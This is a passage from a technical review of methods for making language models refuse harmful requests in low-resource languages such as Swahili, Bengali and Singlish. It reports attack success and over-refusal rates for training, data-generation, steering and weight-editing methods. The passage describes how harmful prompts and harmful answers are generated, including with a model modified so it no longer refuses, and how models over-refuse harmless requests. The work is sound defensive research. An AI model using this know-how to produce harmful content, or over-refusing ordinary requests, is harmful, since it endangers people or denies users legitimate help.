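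The English gap may matter less than MPO's name suggests. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed target of 1.58 for every pair, Llama's average attack success rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.0% for MPO. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 5.17 out of 10 instead of 5.25. They argue that a separate target for each pair works better, but these figures show no clear advantage. The size of the target does matter, since raising it to 2.0 lowered attack success to 2.1% but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.47. Using the model's own Swahili gap as the target made the model less safe than it was before training.

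The pairs in the target language seem essential. When Yang and colleagues also trained Llama using MPO with only English, Chinese and Korean data, it gave harmful answers to 28% of the Swahili prompts, the same as with ORPO and more than with KTO.

### Training with translated prompts but no answers

Translating an unsafe answer into Swahili is harder than translating a short question, and commercial tools sometimes refuse to do it. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only prompts in the target languages. A developer trains the model on safety data in one language as usual and adds a multilingual consistency loss, which compares the model's internal representations of the same prompt in different languages.

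The loss makes these representations more collinear, meaning that they lie closer to a single line. Cosine similarity is a common way to measure this:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If an English prompt has the activation (3, 4) and its Swahili translation has (6, 8), the similarity is 1, because both point the same way. If the translation has (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the similarity is 0. When the activations of a prompt and its translation point the same way, a model that learns to refuse one should be more likely to refuse the other.

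Consistency alone wouldn't make a model safe, because a model that represented every prompt the same way would be perfectly consistent but couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ordinary safety training has to keep them separate. Bu and colleagues report better safety across several model architectures and training methods, with limited effect on general ability.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another method that needs no answers in the target languages. In self-distillation, a model trains on its own outputs, so the developer doesn't have to write or translate answers. The paper tests ten languages, only four of which were in the training data, and reports lower failure rates than several other methods in high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

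### How LASA links an internal signal to refusal

LASA, a method from Yang and colleagues, gave the largest improvement for Qwen in Swahili. It adds a small classifier at the semantic bottleneck, the middle layer where translations of a prompt cluster by meaning, and then trains the model to use the classifier's output.

This is the classifier that the team trained on English, Chinese and Korean prompts, with the model's weights frozen. It takes the activation h at the bottleneck and produces a single number, z. Its loss is

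−log σ(z) for a harmful prompt, and −log(1 − σ(z)) for a harmless one

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the reward model. If z is 2, the classifier puts the chance of harm at 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the prompt really is harmful and 2.13 if it isn't, so training raises z for harmful prompts and lowers it for harmless ones. The classifier has well under 1% as many parameters as the model.

The team then trained the model itself. Whenever the classifier flags a prompt, the system inserts a short note before the answer, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. The model therefore learns the probability of an answer given both the prompt and the classifier's result:

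P(answer | prompt, z) instead of P(answer | prompt)

The team used KTO for this step, but SFT and ORPO gave similar averages. A Swahili prompt can now lead to a refusal even if the model was never trained on a refusal in Swahili, as long as the classifier detects the harm. LASA needs no safety labels or answers in the target language. Finding the bottleneck requires prompts in several languages, but these can be machine translations.

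On MultiJail, Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 56% to 13%, and Llama's fell from 46% to 8%. On the translated HarmBench prompts, Qwen's rate fell from 86% to 25%, and Llama's fell from 58% to 16%. LASA's advantage was smaller in Bengali, where Llama's HarmBench rate was 17% with LASA and 15% with either KTO or ORPO.

The classifier's position mattered. Llama's average attack success rate was 2.8% with the classifier at the bottleneck, 4.4% with ordinary KTO training, and 8.0% with the classifier at the last layer. This supports the idea that the model had a usable harm signal in Swahili, but that ordinary training on English, Chinese and Korean answers did not connect it to refusal.

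Scores for knowledge, conversation and maths stayed about the same on average, but these tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. A classifier that wrongly flags a Swahili question will prompt the model to refuse it. That could happen often with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, since Balani and Panda found that English-trained probes became much less accurate on such questions in Swahili. Yang and colleagues left out ambiguous requests, whose safety depends on how the model answers.

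LASA also works less well when the harm is implicit. On prompts that used emoji only loosely related to the original request, 11% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4% after ORPO training. In practice, anyone who runs the model also has to run the extra classifier and insert its note, which standard software for open-weight models doesn't do by default.

### When safety transfers

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with 2,889 pairs each, which removes the differences in data size between the mixes. These are some of the attack success rates, with the training language on the left and the test language at the top:

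| Trained on | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | 1.9% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Polish | 5.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| Czech | 5.4% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Lithuanian | 14.9% | 20.3% | 15.1% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 22.1% | 33.0% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 8.1% |

Safety training in one language often works in related languages. Training in Spanish worked well in Portuguese, and training in Polish worked fairly well in Czech, and vice versa. But relatedness does not reliably predict how well training transfers. Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related, but training in Latvian was one of the least effective choices for Lithuanian. Training in French left an attack success rate of 13.4% in Italian but only 1.4% in Slovenian.

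English was the best training language, with an average of 2.5% across the 12 test languages, compared with 20.8% for Latvian. For Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak, training on English pairs worked better than training on pairs in the language itself. The quality of the pairs may partly explain this. A reviewer who read machine translations judged 93 of 100 rejected English answers to be dangerous, but only 63 of 100 Latvian ones. However, the French count was also 63, and French was the second-best training language.

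The starting model may matter more. These Llama models had earlier learned to refuse, mostly in English, and may have retained some of that learning. If so, English pairs could revive that behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch. A national project that trains its own model may therefore get weaker results from 2,889 English pairs.

How well a model knows the target language seems to matter more than relatedness. Zhao and colleagues measured both general knowledge in Swahili, on MMLU, and the effect of MPO:

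| Model | MMLU score in Swahili | Attack success before MPO | Attack success after MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 37.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 98.1% | 92.4% |

Qwen's score was slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama also gained more than Qwen when Yang and colleagues trained both without Swahili data. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and LASA's success with Qwen shows that limited knowledge of a language isn't the only obstacle.

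Li and colleagues found a similar link for toxicity in mGPT. They took 200 prompts in each language and checked how often the model's internal representation of a prompt was closest to that of its English translation. This retrieval accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73, so it accounts for about half the variation between languages. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

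The evidence on model size is mixed. English-only training transferred worse to the lower-resource European languages at 70B than at 8B, but the 70B model kept answering in the user's language and the 8B model often didn't. With LASA, the average attack success rate was about 4% for Qwen models from 7B to 32B. A small team may not be able to afford a large model anyway. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 70B model on six machines with four H200 graphics processors each.

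Models that write out their reasoning before answering may also need the reasoning in their safety data translated. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026), a five-week course project, found that translating this reasoning worked better than training only in English, often even on English tests. The experiment was small, but the larger studies of transfer mostly leave out this kind of model.

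A developer with an open-weight model can run the retrieval check before any training, using a few hundred translated sentences and no safety data. Poor accuracy would suggest that English training is unlikely to help much. Good accuracy is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues tested the link only on toxicity and never in a low-resource language. The developer would still have to train the model and test its refusals in the target language.

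## Building safety data without human annotators

English safety training helps least in the languages a model handles worst, and MPO's success in Swahili depended on some Swahili preference pairs. A developer who can't pay annotators can translate English data, fill in translated templates, have the model generate its own answers, or have a stronger model generate the data. Each method uses models in place of human annotators, so the result depends on how well those models handle the language.

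### Translating English examples

English training data is plentiful and often free, but ordinary machine translation damages some of it. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) lists code, web addresses, file paths, tables and mathematical symbols among the content that translation software corrupts. Software that translates line by line can also break the connection between sentences.

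The NVIDIA team instead had Llama-3.1-405B translate each whole prompt or answer into Hindi, with instructions to leave such elements unchanged. Another model scored every translation from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting, and the team kept only those that scored 5 on all five. The team also checked whether each translated answer still fitted its question. About half of the 200,000 examples passed both checks.

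The team then used SFT to train a small Hindi model on 200,000 English examples and varying amounts of the Hindi data. All the tests were in Hindi:

| Hindi data added | Open questions (1–5) | Maths | Following instructions | Conversation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| 20,000 filtered | 4.12 | 38.7% | 45.4% | 4.32 |
| 40,000 filtered | 4.29 | 40.8% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
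| 100,000 filtered | 4.15 | 40.9% | 46.4% | 4.62 |
| 200,000 unfiltered | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% | 4.43 |

Lemofouet and colleagues say the study shows that 40,000 filtered examples match or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones, which is true of three of the four tests but not of maths. When the Hindi text came from Google's translation service, the unfiltered set did better on three of the four tests. Unfiltered data also did better on three of four after the team added a DPO stage and compared all the filtered data with all the unfiltered data, regardless of translator. The differences are mostly small, and the conversation test had only 40 prompts. Filtering seems mainly to save training time, with little loss of quality.

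The first 20,000 Hindi examples brought most of the improvement, but the English examples remained useful. With 40,000 Hindi examples and no English, the model scored 34.7% in maths, six points lower than with both languages.

None of these tests measured safety. About 5% of the data was unsafe material, which language models often refuse to translate. The team used a guard model, a classifier that checks text for harm, to find these examples and sent them all to Google's service. The safety examples therefore got the kind of translation the study was trying to improve on.

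Translation errors could be especially damaging in safety training data. A mistake like the one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car would pair a harmless question with a refusal. Translation can also soften a harmful request. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one project that developed a translation method to preserve toxicity in Singlish, Singapore's English creole.

### Templates that are safe to translate

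MSafeTemp, the collection behind the 60-language test described earlier, avoids the refusal problem by replacing harmful words with labelled slots before translation. Neuwinger and colleagues used Google's Gemma-4-31B to make the replacements. The remaining sentence is harmless, so a model will translate it.

Take an invented template, "Write a post urging [group] to join [activity]". The pipeline would fill it in three ways:

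| Version | Group | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Football fans | A harassment campaign against a referee |
| Harmless | Football fans | A charity run for their club |
| Local | A real extremist movement in the country | A harassment campaign against a local minority |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B checked each template before and after translation, and Gemma repaired the passages it flagged. Gemma also wrote two paraphrases of each template, then filled in the original and both paraphrases up to five times each, so one English prompt could yield 15 harmful prompts per language. It rewrote the whole sentence around each new term, because inserting a word can change the form of nearby words. For example, Polish nouns need the right case ending, and Zulu words change with the class of the noun.

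For the local versions, Gemma wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing groups, organisations, events and institutions. The researchers reviewed by hand only the cards for the few languages they had used to develop the method, and another model checked the rest.

The result is about 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, all derived from 2,500 English originals. About 207,000 are harmless and 97,000 are local. The researchers set aside 500 of the originals, and everything made from them, for testing.

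Harmless prompts were the hardest to produce. The judge rejected about 1% of the harmful prompts but 48% of the harmless candidates. In the HarmBench-based test set, about three-quarters of the rejected harmless candidates were still unsafe. Changing a few words may not be enough to make a harmful prompt harmless.

The expert review described earlier showed the same weakness, since about a third of the harmless labels failed. The experts did find the writing natural, rating it 4.4 out of 5 on average. The review was small, with 600 judgements.

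Local terms are also scarce in some languages. The Swahili card has 19 entries, the fewest of any language, and five of them account for 77% of the local terms in the Swahili prompts. A model trained on these prompts would learn about a narrow set of local harms.

### Training on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues trained several open models on this data in two stages. The SFT stage used refusals of harmful prompts, helpful answers to harmless ones, and general instruction data. Gemma generated the safety answers, and GPT-OSS-120B checked them.

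For the DPO stage, each model answered the training prompts several times, and the judge labelled the answers. A harmful prompt produced a preference pair only if the model had sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected one was a refusal. If the model hadn't refused on its own, the researchers instructed it to.

These are the results on the multilingual HarmBench prompts, averaged over 60 languages, with scores on GSM8K, a maths test, in the last two columns:

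| Model | Attack success: before / SFT / DPO | Over-refusal: before / SFT / DPO | Maths before | Maths after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% / 3.0% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 13.4% / 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% / 3.0% / 1.3% | 23.2% / 13.5% / 6.0% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% / 4.3% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 28.4% / 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% / 1.7% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 14.1% / 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |

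SFT produced most of the reduction in compliance with harmful requests in the three models that had often complied with them. DPO mainly reduced over-refusal because of the composition of its data. Apertus rarely complied with harmful prompts after SFT, so only 5,088 of its 58,272 DPO pairs concerned them. The rest taught it to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal.

An English test can miss the side effects of safety training. Olmo's over-refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%, while its average over all 60 languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of these refusals may be mild. When the researchers rechecked answers from Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added came from partial or hedged answers.

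The test and training prompts come from different English originals but the same pipeline, so the models may have learned to recognise the style of the templates. Results on outside benchmarks were weaker. On OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the judge classified about a fifth of the benchmark's prompts as harmful. On a multilingual toxicity benchmark, two of the four models became slightly worse and two slightly better.

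Two other results matter to small developers. The data worked on the pretrained version of Apertus-8B, which had no chat training to build on. A national project that trains its own model starts from a similar position. Apertus-8B's attack success rate fell from 14.2% to 1.5%, and its over-refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 7.7%. The improvement was also nearly as large in languages missing from the training data, such as Hausa and Zulu.

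The training runs used 128 graphics processors, far more than most small teams have access to. But the dataset is free to download under a permissive licence, and Llama and Olmo needed only a 400,000-example sample of the training mix. The study doesn't show how well a few thousand examples would work.

### Choosing between a model's own answers

Most of these approaches still need someone or something to write good answers in the target language. In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), the model being trained writes all the candidate answers itself, and a reward model picks the preference pairs.

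The method, CroCo, starts with 20,000 English prompts from an open instruction dataset and their machine translations into six European languages. The model answers every prompt 64 times in each language. An existing reward model then scores the answers. It was trained only on English preferences, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.

The selection rule uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 64 scores:

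chosen = the answer with the highest score

rejected = the answer whose score is closest to μ − 2σ

Suppose a prompt's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. The target for the rejected answer is then −8. If the highest score is 15 and the lowest are −7 and −19, the rule pairs the answer scoring 15 with the one scoring −7. Earlier work on English found that this target works better than always rejecting the worst answer.

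DPO only needs to know which of two answers is better, so the reward model has to rank answers correctly within each language, but its scores don't have to be comparable between languages. If it scores every Danish answer two points too low, for example, the preference pairs stay the same.

The researchers tested CroCo on two chat models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. On language and knowledge tests, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 comparisons, by at most 3.6 points. The paper's text reports gains for Tiny Aya in 11 of 14, but its results table shows only seven, and no change exceeded 0.6 points. In open-ended conversation, the main LLM judge preferred the trained version of each model in all seven languages. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the researchers trained it separately for each language.

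SFT on the translated answers was much worse. Training on all seven languages together lowered both models' scores in every language by 3.8 to 11.3 points. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose than the Hindi model, which had only been pretrained. This may explain why these results seem to contradict the Hindi ones.

The pairs also worked best when the model being trained had generated them. EuroLLM gained less from pairs that Tiny Aya had generated, though it still avoided the losses caused by SFT.

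These results all concern general quality. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott didn't test whether the models refused harmful requests. One of their examples, an unsafe English prompt, suggests a difficulty, because all four of the EuroLLM answers they show, taken from across the range of scores, are refusals. A pair made from two refusals can teach the model to refuse more helpfully, but not to refuse instead of complying.

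The opposite problem would arise in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. If it refused a given prompt 5% of the time, 64 independent attempts would include at least one refusal 96% of the time. At a 1% refusal rate, that would fall to 47%, and a model that never refuses would produce no usable pairs. The reward model would also have to score the rare refusal above a fluent harmful answer in that language. CroCo might therefore strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse in a language, but is unlikely to create that tendency where it's missing.

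### RefusEU's generated pairs

A stronger model can supply refusals that the target model would never write. Krasnodębska and colleagues used several models to make the RefusEU pairs, with no human annotators in the main process.

One team generated more than 100,000 harmful prompts in each of 12 languages by combining 14 categories of crime with specific activities and ten writing styles. In a trial of possible generators, Mistral-Small-24B was better at producing unsafe prompts than Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote them more readily in English than in languages such as Polish.

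The team then filtered the prompts, keeping only those that two guard models labelled unsafe and that language-detection software confirmed were in the right language. For each remaining prompt, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a refusal, and a version of the model modified to no longer refuse wrote a harmful answer. The team kept a pair only if both guard models labelled the refusal safe and at least one labelled the harmful answer unsafe. This left just over 4,000 pairs per language, or about one for every 25 prompts generated.

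In an audit of 1,200 pairs, every chosen answer was a valid refusal. The rejected answers were less reliable, since the check described earlier found that many in Latvian and French weren't dangerous. When the rejected answer is harmless, DPO still teaches the model to refuse, which may encourage over-refusal. RefusEU contains no harmless prompts to counteract this.

### When copied refusals make a model less safe

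Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Small developers can do this by collecting a commercial model's answers to harmful prompts and using them for SFT. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach made student models less safe, although it seems well suited to such developers.

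Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of MultiJail's prompts. They collected its answers to 28,190 prompts in ten languages from XSafety and trained three open models on them with LoRA, using a single graphics processor. They then tested the students on MultiJail. The last column shows the results after they removed some of the teacher's answers:

| Student | Attack success before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
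|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 percentage points. Qwen's rise was smaller but consistent across repeated runs, while Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA made little difference. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

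Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected that the student was learning unsafe behavior from teacher answers that were safe but borderline. The teacher sometimes discussed a sensitive topic carefully or declined only part of a role-play instead of refusing outright. An LLM judge classed 33% of the teacher's answers as "boundary" cases like these and 57% as simple refusals. A student that copies a careful partial answer may learn to engage with dangerous topics without learning where the teacher stops.

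Training only on the simple refusals made Qwen and Llama safer than they were originally, but Gemma's rate was still more than twice its starting level. Borderline answers therefore can't explain all of Gemma's decline. The filter also removed about 40% of the training data, so part of the benefit may have come from less training. All three students lost four to nine points in maths with either dataset.

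Qwen's results in Swahili, which wasn't in the training data, are also a warning. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Training reduced that share by about ten points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Dahir's Somali test didn't show what would happen to such answers as models improved, but in this case many became harmful.

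### Singlish and the value of harmless examples

A developer without preference pairs can use KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which needs only single answers marked good or bad. It takes the change r in an answer's log-probability since the start of training and compares it with z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. With equal weights for good and bad answers, the losses are:

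good answer: loss = 1 − σ( β · (r − z) )

bad answer: loss = 1 − σ( β · (z − r) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and z is 2. A good answer whose log-probability has risen by 12 has a loss of 0.27, as does a bad answer whose log-probability has fallen by 8. A good answer whose log-probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.55. As the model drifts towards refusing, KTO therefore also trains it to keep assigning high probability to helpful answers to harmless prompts.

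In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), most of them at Singapore's government technology agency, tested KTO on Singlish using SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for Southeast Asia. They placed real posts from Singaporean forums into conversational templates, which gave them authentic language without translation. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts using a list of harmful Singlish terms. The researchers labelled SEA-Lion's original answers as bad for unsafe prompts and good for safe ones.

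They trained on 25,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe. The safe prompts had only one answer each, so DPO couldn't use them:

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
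| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The last row shows that without the safe prompts, KTO caused even more over-refusal than DPO, so its advantage came from those prompts, not the formula. A developer could give DPO the same benefit by pairing helpful answers with unnecessary refusals, as Neuwinger and colleagues did. SFT alone was nearly as good as SFT followed by KTO, and it's simpler.

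Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. Their figure is closer to the refusal rate. If 99.6% of the answers were refusals and 8.7% were toxic, at least 8.3% counted as both, perhaps because some refusals repeated offensive words. Singlish is an easier case than Yoruba or Tajik because much of its vocabulary is English and the model already understood it fairly well.

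### Costs and language coverage

The studies differ in how many languages they cover and in how much of the work other models have to do in those languages:

| Method | Starting material | Languages in training data | What models must do in the target language | Refusal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective translation | English examples | Hindi, English | Translate and judge | No |
| MSafeTemp | 2,500 harmful English prompts | 44 | Translate, write and judge | Yes |
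| CroCo | 20,000 English prompts | 11 | Translate, write and rank answers | No |
| RefusEU | Crime categories and writing styles | 12 | Write and judge | Yes |
| Distillation from o1-mini | 28,190 existing prompts | 10 | Write the answers | Yes |
| KTO on Singlish | Forum posts | Singlish | Write refusals | Yes |

At the rates that Banerjee and colleagues paid for machine-made preferences, 4,000 pairs would cost $40 to $80, a small fraction of the price of human labels. Heavy filtering, like that of RefusEU, which discarded most of its prompts, would raise that cost. Computing can cost much more. The CroCo experiments took about 8,000 GPU hours in total, though a developer working on one language would need only a fraction of that. Distillation had the lowest reported hardware needs but also the worst safety results.

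Small developers can avoid most of the generation costs by starting with MSafeTemp or RefusEU, if their language is included. Neither covers Somali, Tajik or Twi. A developer could run the same steps in those languages, but the filters depend on how well the underlying models handle the language. If the generator writes poor Tajik and the judge model can't detect it, bad examples will pass every check. Selective translation worked in Hindi partly because Llama-3.1-405B already translated Hindi well, which human annotators had confirmed before the team chose the model.

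One speaker of the language can catch some of these errors. In the MSafeTemp review, a session of 40 prompts took about half an hour. Forty prompts are too few to measure an error rate precisely, but they would probably reveal a problem as common as the one with MSafeTemp's harmless labels.

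## Steering the model or editing a few of its weights

The quality of translated and generated training data is limited by the models that write it. A developer who has a model's weights can instead reuse the refusal behavior that the model already has in English and other high-resource languages. One way is steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes an answer. Another is to change a small share of the weights, through a single calculation or a short training run.

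### The few-shot gate

In the models Aziz and colleagues tested, harmful prompts in low-resource languages still activated the harmfulness direction, but more weakly than those in high-resource languages. Adding the direction for every prompt would restore refusals but also make the model refuse harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues therefore add it only when a small classifier, which they call a few-shot latent gate, classifies the prompt as harmful.

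To build the gate, they computed a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per language. Together, the ten directions define a ten-dimensional subspace. A prompt's position in it takes only ten numbers, z(x), instead of thousands. A simple formula turns them into one score:

g(x) = w · z(x) + c

The team trained only the ten weights in w and the constant c, using the prompts from the large languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. It then chose the threshold τ that best sorted the training examples.

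If g(x) is above τ, the system adds the harmfulness direction v to the activation h at one layer:

h → h + λv

The strength λ is the upper-quartile score for harmful prompts in the large languages minus the lower-quartile score for harmless ones. If these quartiles were, for example, 8 and 1, λ would be 7, and a harmful Khmer prompt that scored 4 would move to 11, well above the range where the model usually answers. For prompts judged harmless, the method weakens the same signal to prevent needless refusals.

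Aziz and colleagues measured selectivity, the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, in six low-resource languages:

| Model | No steering | Gate without target-language examples | Gate with 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Two earlier steering methods did much worse with the same data. CAST, which also steers only when a prompt meets a condition, reached a selectivity of 33.6. That is no better than the average of 34.0 without steering, which is therefore the more useful comparison for the gate. AdaSteer, which sets the strength separately for each prompt, reached 6.8 because it refused more than half of the harmless requests. When trained on its authors' own data, it averaged about 29.

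Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without any examples in the target language, but Llama got worse. It refused fewer harmful prompts in all six languages, and in Khmer its refusal rate for them fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. This is probably because when the gate misses a harmful prompt, the method weakens the prompt's harmfulness signal, which makes a refusal even less likely. With 32 examples per class, Llama did better than the original model in every language. A developer who skips the target-language examples therefore risks making the model less safe.

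The examples can sometimes come from a language other than the target. For Gemma, a gate calibrated in one low-resource language was almost as accurate in the other five, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that peaks at 1) of 0.908, compared with 0.912 in the language it was calibrated in. For Llama, the score dropped from 0.804 in the calibration language to 0.628 in the others.

Some of the gains came with more over-refusal. On average, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. But Qwen's refusal rate for harmless prompts in Sinhala rose from 11.6% to 25.6%. Over-refusal could be higher for questions that merely sound dangerous, which this test didn't include.

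The gate added at most 2.2% to generation time. Steering hardly changed scores on a multilingual knowledge test, but this is weak evidence that it does no damage. The unsteered models scored between 23.0% and 34.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. Aziz and colleagues measured 28.9% for Gemma in Swahili, while Zhao and colleagues measured 52.4% on a similar test, which suggests that Aziz and colleagues' test set-up lowered the scores.

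The team also tried prompts from IndoSafety, which native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% for Llama. This is good evidence that the gate isn't just detecting the style of machine-translated prompts. The method was less effective on prompts about local religious, ethnic or political sensitivities. Llama failed to refuse about half of those, even though the gate had flagged them and added the direction.

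### Soteria and language-specific attention heads

The gate has to run alongside the model. Editing the weights avoids this because it produces an ordinary model file. Lemofouet and colleagues group three such methods under the hypothesis that safety behaviour is located in an identifiable part of the model.

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) looked for that part in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 1,000 of them. To find the heads that matter most for a given language, they translated five simple tasks into that language, including naming a country's capital, giving a word's opposite and sorting news headlines by topic.

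They gave the model several solved examples followed by a new question, then repeated the test with the example answers shuffled. During the shuffled run, they replaced one head's output with its average output from the unshuffled runs and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A rise from 20% to 26%, for instance, would be an effect of six points. They averaged each head's effect over many prompts and selected the heads with the largest effects.

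Soteria then shifts the output weights of these heads, about 3% of the model's parameters, away from a pattern associated with harmful answers. The heads are chosen for their role in handling the language, and none of the five tasks used to choose them involves refusing a request.

The team tested four models in 12 languages, of which they class Tamil, Bengali and Telugu as low-resource. They also built a shared version that uses heads important in at least three-quarters of the languages. These are its average attack success rates on MultiJail, before and after the edit:

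| Model | Five high-resource languages | Three low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 19% | 39% → 23% |
| Qwen2 7B | 23% → 11% | 30% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 30% → 16% | 12% → 3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 20% → 4% | 22% → 19% |

Three of the four models improved less in the low-resource languages, where Phi barely improved. Results also varied widely within a group. Llama's rate fell from 52% to 22% in Tamil but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali.

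The shared version made Phi less safe in five of the 12 languages on XThreatBench, a benchmark that Banerjee, Layek and colleagues created with 250 prompts per language. In Thai, Phi's attack success rate rose from 5% to 16%. These results contradict the paper's claim that the shared version consistently lowers attack success.

The results for the version with separate heads for each language are harder to interpret. The paper says starting rates in the low-resource languages were often above 60%, but its table for the shared version lists 5% to 52% for the same unedited models on the same benchmark. The paper acknowledges that low-resource languages gained least from the separate version too.

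### Sparse weight editing

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) defined safety neurons as individual units inside a layer whose activity is clearly higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Boosting the English safety neurons made the model safer in several other languages, but by varying amounts. Low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English, so boosting the English ones could miss the neurons that mattered for safety in those languages.

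Their method instead changes the weights leading into the safety neurons, so that a harmful prompt in Bengali produces activity more like that of a harmful prompt in English. It looks for the change ΔW that makes this total as small as possible:

‖X · ΔW − D‖² + γ · ‖X_safe · ΔW‖² + λ · ‖ΔW‖²

X holds the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the other language, and D is the difference between their current activity and the English target, so the first term is small when the edit closes that gap. The second term penalises changes in activity on harmless prompts, whose inputs are X_safe, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ set the strength of these two penalties.

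Real inputs are large matrices, but the solution is easier to see with single numbers:

ΔW = X · D / (X² + γ · X_safe² + λ)

Suppose X is 2, D is 3, and γ and λ are both 1. If harmless prompts don't use this input, X_safe is 0 and ΔW is 1.2, so the harmful prompt's activity rises by 2.4 of the desired 3. If harmless prompts use the input just as much, X_safe is 2 and ΔW is 0.67, so the activity rises by 1.3 for both kinds of prompt. The edit therefore works best where harmful and harmless prompts already produce different activity inside the model. The full matrices also have an exact formula, so the method needs no training run.

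Liang and colleagues tested seven small models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They compared the edit with MPO, the training method that widens a model's preference for safe answers. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts:

| Model and language | Original | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
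| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |

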